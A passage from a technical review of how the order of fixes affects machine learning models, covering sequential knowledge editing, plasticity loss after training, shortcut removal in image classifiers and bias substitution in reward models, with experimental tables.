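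Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*. CounterFact has only 1.1 facts per subject on average, so they built a new collection, S2RKE, with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts for each. They compared sequences of edits about a single subject with sequences in which each edit was about a different subject. They used six editing methods and three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and repeated each test 30 times with different facts. ROME, MEMIT and a related method called PMET scored much worse on the same-subject sequences. The other three methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, were generally less effective, but they performed similarly on both kinds of sequence.

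To isolate the effect of a later edit, Duan and colleagues then looked only at the first edit in a sequence. The first edit scored much lower when the last edit was about the same subject than when it was about a different one. In a further test with two MEMIT edits on GPT-J, pairs that shared a subject had keys with a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often in those pairs.

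These comparisons use different sets of facts rather than the same facts in different orders, so they do not measure an order gap directly. Together with the formula, though, they suggest that the earlier edit is the one at risk. If a developer updates a footballer's club and then his citizenship, the model may lose the club update, while in the reverse order it may lose the citizenship update. If the earlier update were lost each time, the two models would give different answers about the player.

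Duan and colleagues also found that same-subject facts scored worse even when they installed all the edits at once, with no first or last edit, so order does not cause this conflict. When edits are made in sequence, their order mainly determines which of the conflicting facts scores worse.

Keys can be similar for other reasons too. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *EAMET*, found that MEMIT almost completely failed to install twin-city facts in the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. They attribute this to the wording of the prompts. Every prompt has the same words before the subject, as in "The twin city of Lyon is", and because the model reads from left to right, those words influence the key at the subject's last token. A developer who checks for conflicts only by comparing subjects would miss such cases.

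### Accumulated noise

Edits to unrelated facts also overlap a little, and over a long sequence these small overlaps add up. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, split each rank-one update into two vectors, ΔW_i = α_i β_iᵀ. The vector α_i is the change the edit makes to the output, and β_i controls which keys trigger that change and how strongly. When the model looks up the key k_e of fact e, edit i contributes (k_eᵀβ_i) α_i. Ideally this contribution would be zero for every edit except e's own. Cao and colleagues define the noise on fact e as the difference between what all the edits contribute and what its own edit contributes:

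noise_e = ‖Σ_i ΔW_i k_e‖² − ‖ΔW_e k_e‖².

False triggering and alignment between the output changes both make the noise larger. False triggering occurs when k_eᵀβ_i is not zero for an edit unrelated to fact e. Alignment is measured by α_iᵀα_j, and stray changes that point in similar directions build up much faster than perpendicular ones.

Cao and colleagues applied long sequences of CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and Llama 3. Editing success declined as the average noise rose, and dropped sharply once the noise passed a threshold. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit produced far less false triggering than MEMIT, but its performance still declined over long sequences. Once interference has built up, Cao and colleagues' own method therefore also keeps the output change of each new edit nearly perpendicular to those of earlier edits, which reduces the alignment between them. The published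 version, *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), reports a 16.8% improvement in editing performance over the strongest competing method.

The noise formula counts all other edits the same way, whether they came before or after the edit to fact e. The later ones matter more for the effect of order, because edit e can correct for the earlier ones when it sets its own value.

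The threshold also affects how much the order of edits matters. If performance declined steadily with noise, two orders with slightly different noise would have only slightly different scores. But performance drops sharply at the threshold, so if one order crosses it a few hundred edits before another, their scores differ greatly until the second crosses it too.

### Edits sorted by difficulty

Liu and colleagues tested whether order matters by rearranging the first 4,000 CounterFact edits. They ranked the edits by difficulty, which they defined as the size of the weight change that MEMIT would make for each fact in the original model. They then ran the edits in three orders: the default, easy to hard, and hard to easy.

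A "hard" edit here is one that makes a large change to the weights, which does not necessarily make it likely to fail. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues installed facts one at a time, each in a fresh copy of the model. With MEMIT, the quarter of facts with the longest new values scored 93.0, compared with 88.5 for all facts. The length of the new value is closely related to the size of the weight change, though they are different measures. The low scores in the hard-first order therefore more likely reflect damage that builds up over the sequence than trouble with individual edits.

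The score in this test combines three success rates through their harmonic mean, an average that a single low rate pulls down strongly. They are the shares of cases in which

- the new answer is more probable than the old one on the edited prompt;
- the same holds for a rephrased prompt;
- the correct answer is still more probable than the new one for related subjects that nobody edited.

Each rate compares two answers, so a model choosing at random would score about 50%. After all 20,877 edits, MEMIT's three rates on Llama 3 were 51%, 51% and 49%. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset where the model has to produce the right answer itself, MEMIT succeeded on less than 1% of edited questions after a similarly long sequence. A score near 50% therefore indicates a broken model rather than one that has kept half its edits.

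| Method | Edits applied | Default order | Easy first | Hard first | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1,500 | 81.76 | 82.77 | 54.70 | 28.07 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | 52.85 | 50.32 | 50.76 | 2.53 |
| AlphaEdit, anchored | 1,500 | 86.25 | 84.91 | 87.68 | 2.77 |
| AlphaEdit, anchored | 4,000 | 83.44 | 82.01 | 83.76 | 1.75 |
| MEMIT | 300 | 85.87 | 84.88 | 51.52 | 34.35 |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 50.57 | 50.54 | 50.37 | 0.20 |
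| MEMIT, anchored | 300 | 90.56 | 90.76 | 90.94 | 0.38 |
| MEMIT, anchored | 1,000 | 80.32 | 78.98 | 68.59 | 11.73 |

Without anchoring, hard-first AlphaEdit had almost collapsed by 1,500 edits, while the other two orders still scored above 80. By 4,000 edits, all three had collapsed. MEMIT showed the same pattern at 300 and 1,000 edits. The order affected when the collapse happened much more than whether it happened. Starting with the easy edits helped little, scoring one point higher than the default order for AlphaEdit at 1,500 edits and one point lower for MEMIT at 300.

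The 28-point spread reflects which edits each model has received as well as their order. After 1,500 of the 4,000 edits, the hard-first model has received the 1,500 largest and the easy-first model the 1,500 smallest. The models have all received the same facts only at 4,000 edits, and by then the ones without anchoring are broken, so their similar scores are weak evidence that they are alike. The MEMIT rows stop at 1,000 edits and never compare models given the same facts. Order still matters to a developer with 4,000 corrections to make, because it affects how many she can make before the model fails. But these results don't show that two working models with the same 4,000 edits would differ by anything like 28 points.

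The cleanest comparison in the table is anchored AlphaEdit at 4,000 edits, where all three models had the same facts and still worked. Their scores differed by 1.75 points. Liu and colleagues report only one score for each order and no error bars, so even this difference could be due to chance.

Anchoring cut the early spread from 28.07 to 2.77 points for AlphaEdit and from 34.35 to 0.38 for MEMIT. This fits the compounding explanation, because a sequence can't begin with unusually long values if all new values have the same length. For AlphaEdit, the hard-first order went from worst to best. But norm growth cannot be the whole explanation, because at 1,000 edits anchored MEMIT scored 80.32 in the default order and 68.59 with the hard edits first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single fixed length may be too rigid when the difficulty of the edits changes over time.

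### Random orders and shuffled languages

Dai and colleagues found much smaller differences when they shuffled 10,000 edits. Their method, EAMET, computes a target vector for each fact in turn, pushing its similarities to the earlier targets to match the similarities between the corresponding keys. It then writes all 10,000 facts into the weights together. The order can therefore influence the targets, but no fact starts from weights that an earlier fact has changed. The test provides little evidence about edits made one after another to the same matrix.

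They applied the edits to Llama 2 in the original order and in three random shuffles, and required the model to produce the new answer itself. On CounterFact, the original order succeeded on 89.1% of edited prompts and the shuffles on 88.2% to 89.1%. On ZsRE, the original order reached 89.5% and the shuffles 87.0% to 87.6%. The gap was larger for rephrased ZsRE questions, where the original order reached 81.3% and the shuffles 76.1% to 77.5%.

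Dai and colleagues conclude that EAMET is robust to order and suspect that the decline on ZsRE has to do with how the collection is arranged. ZsRE originally lists facts about the same subject next to each other, and shuffling separates them. CounterFact has no such groups to break up because, they say, every fact in it has its own subject. The results support this explanation, since the three shuffles scored within 1.4 points of one another on the rephrased questions but all scored about 4 to 5 points below the original order.

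Sun and colleagues came closer to testing successive edits. Their method, LangEdit, installs facts in batches of 100 and restricts each batch's changes to the model to directions that should leave earlier batches undisturbed. They installed 400 facts in each of six languages (English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese), or 2,400 edits in all, in Llama 3. A smaller test used 800 facts each in English and Chinese. In both tests, they shuffled the order of the languages three times.

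| Test | Order | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six languages | Original | 82.54 | 77.53 | 31.90 |
| Six languages | Shuffled | 81.69 | 76.75 | 32.77 |
| Two languages | Original | 73.18 | 66.95 | 31.11 |
| Two languages | Shuffled | 72.97 | 67.11 | 30.09 |

Changing the order of languages moved no score by more than about one point, and some scores rose while others fell. Sun and colleagues conclude that the order matters very little. In the six-language test, the score on edited questions fell by a small amount, 0.85 points. The drop may well be real, because it is larger than the standard deviation of 0.14 they report across repeated runs of the original order.

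Their table also combines the three shuffles into a single row, so if one order helped and another did harm, the difference might not be visible. They shuffled languages instead of single facts, so the test doesn't measure whether the order of edits within a language matters.

### What separates the large differences from the small ones

The studies differ in several ways, so they cannot show which difference matters most. The most likely candidate is how close the models were to collapse. In the norm-anchoring test, every spread above ten points comes from a comparison in which at least one model had already failed or was well on its way to failing. The LangEdit shuffles used a method that coped well with the whole sequence. On the same 2,400 edits, Sun and colleagues found that a model edited with MEMIT answered only 1.5% of the edited questions correctly. Shuffling the languages under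 MEMIT might have shown no difference because the model would have been ruined in every order.

How close a sequence of edits brings a model to collapse depends on the model as well as the editing method. Without anchoring, MEMIT lasted 400 edits on Llama 3 and 1,600 on GPT-J. An order that is harmless for 300 edits on one model could therefore damage another.

The kind of reordering also matters, because sorting by difficulty produces extreme sequences that random shuffling almost never does. If the 2,000 largest of 4,000 edits are classed as hard, they will typically make up between 48% and 52% of the first 1,500 edits in a random order, but all of them in a hard-first order. Three random shuffles of thousands of edits are a weak test of how much order can matter, because by any given point all three have applied a similar mix of hard and easy edits. Real corrections rarely arrive at random.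 A news event can produce a run of edits about one person, and a developer may save the difficult cases for last.

Overlap between the edits seems to have a smaller effect on average scores, but the average can stay the same even when different facts survive. The three reordering tests report averages over all facts and do not list which ones survived in each order. A more direct test would apply a few hundred edits, including pairs that share a subject, in several random orders and with repeated seeds. It would stop before the model collapses and compare the surviving facts one by one.

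## Do early fixes limit what later ones can do?

A later fix can undo an earlier one, but an earlier fix can also make a later one harder to install. This is rigidity, a reduced ability to learn something new because of earlier training. To measure it, researchers train one copy of a model on fix A and then on fix B, train another copy on B alone, and compare the two copies' scores on B. Several experiments from 2026 found rigidity, while in others the earlier training helped.

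### How AlphaEdit protects old outputs

Some editing methods restrict later fixes on purpose. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, add one step to a locate-then-edit method. Before changing the weight matrix W, they remove every part of the change that would alter W's output on inputs the model should handle as before. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of those inputs. A change Δ alters their outputs by ΔK₀. If ΔK₀ = 0, then

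(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀,

and the outputs stay the same. The input directions that such a change can use make up the null space of K₀.

Nobody has a full list of what a model knows, so Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia. They compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the keys use each direction. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as free. They then build a projection matrix P from the free directions. Multiplying an update by P removes the part of the update that lies outside those directions.

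P depends only on K₀ and stays the same as edits accumulate. AlphaEdit protects earlier edits in a weaker way, with a penalty. Each update minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²,

where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and target values of the new facts and K_p holds the keys of all earlier edits. The three terms are the error on the new facts, the size of the update, and the disturbance to earlier edits.

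The last term lets an early edit weaken a later one. Suppose a new fact's key lies entirely in the free directions and has squared length s, and m earlier edits had the same key. Minimising the sum then moves the output only s/(s + ms + 1) of the way to its new value. With s = 9, the edit covers 90% of the distance if there are no earlier edits, 47% after one, and 20% after four. If the earlier keys are perpendicular to the new one, the edit still covers 90% however many there are. Edits to facts about the same subject are the most likely to be weakened this way, because their keys are so similar.

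The penalty did little harm over moderately long sequences of edits. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one on 98.9% of edited prompts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT.

### Strict protection and the order of fixes

In the example with two weights, fix A requires x = 1 and fix B requires x + y = 0. Under strict protection, the second fix may not undo the first. If A comes first, it moves the model to (1, 0). The developer may then change only y, so B moves the model to (1, −1). If B comes first, it already holds at the start, and A may move the model only along the line x + y = 0, which also leads to (1, −1). Both fixes hold in either order, and the order gap is zero. The same is true of any set of compatible linear requirements if the developer always makes the smallest permitted change, because every order ends at the point nearest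 the start that satisfies them all.

A third fix, C, requires y = 1. The two weights can satisfy any two of the fixes but not all three. Under strict protection, the last fix fails completely because the first two leave no direction in which the weights can change. Without protection, the last fix works but damages the earlier ones. Protection therefore puts late fixes at risk instead of early ones, and once no free directions remain, the order determines which fixes the model ends up with.

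### Protecting several domains at once

*MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) edits a model on one domain after another, including factual knowledge, safety-related behaviour and sentiment classification. An update that preserves all the domains has to lie in the null space of each one. The intersection of these null spaces, called the common null space, can't be larger than the smallest of them and may be much smaller.

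Suppose a layer's inputs have 100 independent directions and two domains occupy 60 each. If the developer protects only one domain, 40 directions remain free. Protecting both still leaves 40 if they occupy the same 60, but only 30 if they share 50, because together they occupy 70. They must share at least 20, since there are only 100 directions. If they share exactly 20, they occupy all 100, and a third fix can't change the matrix without disturbing at least one of them.

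As Liang and colleagues point out, the final common null space is the same in every order, because a direction is free only if no domain uses it. But the order changes which constraints apply to each fix. Suppose there are 100 directions, domain A occupies 60, domain B occupies 20 others, and each fix has to preserve the domains fixed before it. If A is fixed first, B's fix can use 40 directions. If B is fixed first, A's fix can use 80. Either way, 20 remain for a third domain.

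This assumes that each domain's keys stay fixed. But editing lower layers changes the keys in higher ones, so the space a domain occupies can also depend on the order of edits. Liang and colleagues found that some pairs of domains interfered only mildly when edited in turn, while others interfered catastrophically. They measure how much the common null space shrinks and use this Conflict Index to choose an order.

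### Do long editing sequences run out of room?

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) extended the original AlphaEdit tests from 3,000 CounterFact edits to 10,000. The table gives the percentage of edited prompts on which the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
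| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

All four models had fallen to chance level by 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have become saturated, leaving no free directions for new edits. But GPT-J's recovery is hard to reconcile with this explanation, since further edits cannot free any directions. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

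The norm-anchoring experiments give a stronger reason for doubt. Anchoring kept AlphaEdit from collapsing at 4,000 edits on Llama 3 without any change to the projection, so the free directions had not run out by then. Growth of the weights is the more likely cause of the collapse. The limit also depends on which facts are edited. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that after about 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, success was 86.1% on ZsRE but only 6.4% on FEVER, a fact-checking collection.

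None of these scores separates rigidity from forgetting, because each averages over early and late edits. To test for rigidity, researchers would have to check each batch of edits immediately after installing it.

### Chat and mathematics in both orders

Reinforcement learning experiments separate the two effects more cleanly. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-weight model, on mathematics and general chat. The model earned a reward for each correct mathematics answer, and a second model scored its chat responses. Each training stage went through its data twice.

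| Training | Mathematics score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 |

Each score averages three tests. The chat score can be negative, because one of its tests runs from −100 to 100.

When mathematics followed chat, the chat score fell from 47.9 to 41.0, a loss of 6.9 points to forgetting. When chat followed mathematics, the chat score reached only 38.3, which was 9.6 points lower than after chat training alone. This second loss was due to rigidity. The order gap is the difference between these losses, 2.7 points in favour of chat first. In any pair of fixes, a fix loses points to forgetting if it comes first and to rigidity if it comes second, so a small order gap can hide large losses in both orders. Mathematics lost 1.3 points to forgetting and 0.9 to rigidity.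 Cai and colleagues give one score per configuration and no error bars, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues attribute the rigidity to low entropy, which means that a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. Their reinforcement learning method scores each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same prompt, so the model learns nothing when all the attempts earn the same reward. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy and chat training raised it, so a model that began with mathematics entered chat training with less variety to learn from. They conclude that domains which preserve entropy should come first. The evidence is a correlation, though, and doubling the mathematics training did not increase the rigidity. The chat score afterwards was 39.3, compared with 38.3 without the doubling.

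The result also does not hold for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights. Its chat score was 29.2 after chat training alone and 31.0 when mathematics training came first, so there was no sign of rigidity. Training on mathematics after chat cut the score to −0.1. Mathematics first therefore gave a chat score about 31 points higher than chat first, and nearly all of this order gap came from forgetting.

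Two Qwen models that looked similar after two stages differed much more after a third. Cai and colleagues added training on instruction following, which rewards a model for meeting explicit constraints such as avoiding commas. The model trained on chat and then mathematics finished with scores of 39.2 on instruction following and 59.9 on mathematics. The model trained on mathematics and then chat finished with 26.2 and 0.9. This second model still did well on general questions, so its mathematics score may have collapsed because it stopped giving answers in the expected format.

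### Too much early training

An early fix can also make a model rigid if it goes on for too long. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 4 billion weights supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, with either 2 or 32 passes through the data, followed by the same reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the model trained for 32 passes had a slightly higher average score, 10.0 against 9.1. Reinforcement learning then raised this over-trained model's score by 4.9 points to 14.9, and the other's by 7.9 points to 17.0. The over-trained model's entropy was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the other, so its attempts at a problem varied little.

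The researchers reversed the damage by averaging the over-trained weights with the original model's and resetting a small share of units to their original values. This cut the score to 5.4, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.5. The resulting model was the best starting point for reinforcement learning even though it had the worst test score beforehand. The problem was milder in Qwen3-8B, which they trained to use tools in customer-service tasks. The over-trained version finished at 52.5 and the moderately trained one at 53.8, though the over-trained version did better on one of the two sets of tasks.

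Loss of plasticity is a more general form of rigidity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. Researchers had described it in small networks by 2000. In 2020, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found that a network trained on part of a dataset and then on all of it generalised worse than one trained on all of it from scratch. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that the loss tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks.

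Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the table that stores their vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly the copy's errors fell. They also reset the optimiser before each language, so any lasting effect had to come from the weights.

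Training on earlier languages initially helped most models learn Vietnamese but later hindered them. The smallest models got worse at learning it from the first cycle onwards. A model with 83 million weights got worse only after the seventh cycle, at 280 billion tokens. The number of language blocks before the decline grew roughly as the number of weights to the power 0.83. If that trend continues, a model with a billion weights would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion.

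These quantities are far larger than in any ordinary fix, so a few rounds of safety training alone are unlikely to exhaust a large model's plasticity. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages from the start, so the order of the material isn't the main cause.

### When early fixes help

Ma and colleagues expected early edits to be a growing burden on later ones, and found the opposite with editors that use lifelong normalization. For each edit, such an editor computes how the output of a layer should change to make the new answer more likely. It then subtracts the average of these signals over all edits so far and divides by their standard deviation. After each batch, it updates the average:

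m_new = m_old + (n/N)(batch average − m_old),

where n is the number of edits in the batch and N the total so far. Finally, it calculates a weight change from the normalized signals, with a penalty on large changes.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of early edits by running 20,000 edits on Llama 3 in 200 steps and running only the last 100 steps on a fresh copy. The later edits succeeded more often in the model that had also received the early ones.

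Their explanation is that the signals from different edits share a component that, if left in, would push every update in a similar direction. Subtracting an accurate average of the signals removes this component, so updates for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular and interfere little. An editor that has just started has seen too few edits to estimate the average well. According to their proof, r earlier steps give later edits a head start of roughly r steps in the accuracy of this estimate. The proof assumes that the signals drift more and more slowly as editing continues. Nobody can observe this drift directly, but the editor's running estimates did stabilize.

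Earlier edits therefore seem to help later ones mainly through the editor's statistics, not through anything the model has learned. Ma and colleagues built an editor that first processes some warm-up edits. With Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, warming up the editor on medical facts gave 87.6% success on ZsRE, compared with 87.4% for warm-up edits from ZsRE itself. In another test, leaving out the warm-up lowered success only from 78.9% to 77.0%. Warming up the editor in advance can therefore give the first real edits most of the advantage that later ones would otherwise have.

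Earlier training can also help later training through the weights alone. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of a 0.6-billion-weight model on a simple two-button game. In each pair, the first copy earned rewards that depended on its answers, and its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. Schulz then reset the optimiser and trained both copies on a new version of the game. The first copy improved more than its twin in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.0 percentage points. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the twins, which suggests that rewards tied to the answers had helped and that arbitrary ones had done little harm.

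Part of the advantage came from practising different answers. But in a second experiment both copies trained on identical answers, and the copy whose rewards depended on the answers still learned faster afterwards. The task was tiny, so we can't infer much about real fixes from the size of the effect. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the advantage, because the faster learners started behind the slower ones on two of the four answer patterns in the new game.

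### What decides the direction of the effect

An early fix does not affect a later one when the two use separate directions in the weights and the early fix is short enough to preserve the variety of the model's outputs. Two edits with perpendicular keys, for example, barely affect each other. An early fix limits a later one when a method protects directions that the later one needs, or when the early fix makes the model's outputs vary too little for reinforcement learning to learn much from them. An early fix helps when it leaves something the later one can use, such as better statistics in the editor or weights that respond more readily to rewards.

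How a developer carries out an early fix can therefore matter as much as its place in the sequence. Cai and colleagues found that a strict reward for correctly formatted answers in the mathematics stage lowered the mathematics score at first, but allowed it to keep rising during the chat stage. Without that reward, the model scored higher before chat training and then lost much of the gain.

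## What if fixing one failure brings out another?

The experiments described so far started from a fixed list of failures. In practice, a fix can change the list by creating a new failure or exposing one that another failure had hidden. Two developers who start with the same model but fix different failures first may therefore find different failures next and apply different fixes. This can happen even when no fix damages an earlier one through shared weights.

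### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Some of the clearest evidence comes from image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. If most training photographs of boats show water, for example, a classifier can learn to identify boats by the water and may then fail to recognise a boat on a trailer.

Earlier methods for removing shortcuts assumed that the training data contained only one. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when there are several. In their UrbanCars dataset, a classifier is meant to tell two types of car apart by their bodies, but it can also use the background or a second object. The researchers labelled all three in every image so they could measure accuracy separately on images where one or both shortcuts were misleading.

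Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that in these results, when a method treated only one shortcut, the model did worse on images where only the other was misleading, but better on images where both were.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, found the same pattern on UrbanCars with Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to training images that a first model got wrong. The method closed the accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds but widened the gap caused by misleading objects to 16.4 percentage points. Even so, accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 20.0% to 71.2%.

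### How treating one shortcut exposes another

Alavi explains the effect with a simplified classifier that adds up evidence. Each feature has a salience, which is how strongly it influences the answer. The core feature, such as the car's body, always points to the right answer. A shortcut adds its salience when it points to the right answer and subtracts it when it points to the wrong one. The total is the margin, and the classifier is right when the margin is above zero. Once a developer treats a shortcut, it no longer affects the margin.

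Suppose the core has a salience of 2, the background 4 and the object 3. The table gives the margin for each kind of image.

| Misleading shortcuts | Nothing treated | Background treated | Object treated | Both treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Object only | 3 | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| Background only | 1 | 5 | −2 | 2 |
| Both | −5 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The original classifier fails only when both shortcuts are misleading. If the developer treats the background first, the classifier also starts to fail on images where only the object is misleading, because the background no longer outweighs the object. If she treats the object first, it starts to fail on images where only the background is misleading. The next failure she finds depends on which shortcut she treated first.

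Both orders lead to the same margins once the developer has treated both shortcuts. In this model, order affects the final result only if she stops early or never discovers the second shortcut. Alavi proves that the lowest margin always rises as she treats more shortcuts, even though some groups get worse along the way. She can stop when the core outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, and treating the most salient ones first gets her to that point with the fewest fixes. If the object's salience were 1 instead of 3, she could stop after treating only the background, but not after treating only the object.

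Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds, where the background and a watermark both served as shortcuts. Correcting for the background alone cut accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting for the watermark alone cut accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after correcting for the background, 85.8% after correcting for the watermark and 98.2% after correcting for both.

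The side effects were larger when Alavi added four artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs. When he treated a shortcut that had been helping the model while another was still misleading it, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. The theory correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes. It also predicted that accuracy would stay the same on images whose misleading shortcuts had all been treated, but accuracy on those images fell by 8.5 points.

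Alavi trained a new network for each combination of treated shortcuts in the cat-and-dog test. The results therefore show which failures a developer would face after each set of fixes, but they can't show whether the order would affect the final network if the same network received the fixes one after another.

Some failures are hard to find until others are fixed. In a version with eight shortcuts, Alavi changed one at a time and checked whether the model's answer changed. In three of five runs, this check found none of the shortcuts, because the other seven were enough to keep the answer the same. A more sensitive check, which measured changes in the margin, found all eight. In one of the bird experiments, an automated search found the watermark only after the background had been treated.

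### Biases in reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they correct a reward model. Reward models often give higher scores for features that only loosely indicate quality, such as length or a confident tone, and reinforcement learning trains a language model to produce whatever scores well. Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one of these biases can redirect training towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

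They demonstrated it by training a language model with 3 billion weights using the corrected reward

R_new = R − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

where R is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of a penalty on length. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four seeds each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
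| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

After training with a penalty on length, the model gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its stated confidence became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which suggests the penalty was the cause. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, which the penalty discourages.

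A developer who began with this length penalty might next have to fix overconfidence, while one who began with overconfidence might find a different problem. Lamparth and colleagues warn that each round of correction can shift a bias elsewhere, leaving the next round to correct it, but they did not test the corrections in both orders.

Standard tests of a reward model can miss such substitutions because they use a fixed set of answers, while training leads the language model to produce new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the same correction to the same reward model, with the same test set, succeeds or fails depending on the language model that training starts from. Earlier fixes change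 that starting model, so the same correction could succeed early in a sequence and fail later.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None came with enough evidence to certify success:

- Five had at least one result in which the quality of the answers fell, although for two of them the fall appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests.
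- Twelve improved quality, but their developers had not measured enough other features to rule out a substitution.
- Thirteen lacked a measurement that isolated the correction's effect on the quality of the trained model's answers.

These figures mostly reflect missing measurements, so they do not show how common substitution is. Even in the five cases where quality fell, the evidence does not distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

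### A length bias that changed direction

A correction can also replace a bias with its opposite. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. For each question they prepared a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words and the unpadded ones 171. A reward model without a length bias would prefer the padded and unpadded correct answers to the wrong one equally often.

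An older reward model favoured padded answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can reverse the bias. But the old and new models also differ in design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

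Lamparth and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing reward models before and after applying a published method that adjusts their scores for length. Across a set of general instructions, the method cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same instruction, all four newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the adjustment, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. A developer who checked only the overall figure would conclude that length bias was fixed and miss the new preference for shorter answers.

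### Five repairs in turn

Fixing one failure does not always bring out serious new ones. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repaired five patterns of mathematical error one after another in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One pattern involved averages that leave out the lowest value, and another fees and change. For each pattern, they generated 100 questions with the same structure but different names and numbers.

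The method searches the model's weight matrices for a small set of rows whose outputs can be switched off to correct the errors without spoiling answers that were already right. It then trains only those rows on corrected solutions. When Liu and colleagues repaired each pattern separately, the method selected less than 1% of the rows it could choose from.

The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in the sequential test with the selected rows switched off. "Alone" means the pattern was the only one repaired. The two models had different error patterns, so their results are not directly comparable.

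| Pattern | Qwen3, alone | Qwen3, just after its turn | Qwen3, after all five | Llama, alone | Llama, just after its turn | Llama, after all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93 | 93 | 99 | 95 | 95 | 91 |
| Second | 91 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 87 | 79 |
| Third | 94 | 97 | 89 | 95 | 100 | 94 |
| Fourth | 76 | 94 | 91 | 95 | 99 | 99 |
| Fifth | 91 | 76 | 76 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

No earlier repair lost more than 8 points, and Qwen3's first repair gained 6. Average accuracy across the five patterns rose from 1.8% to 90.8% in Qwen3 and from 19.6% to 92.6% in Llama. This is good evidence that a model can keep several narrow repairs, but the scores may overstate how well the repairs generalise because they include the questions used for the repairs.

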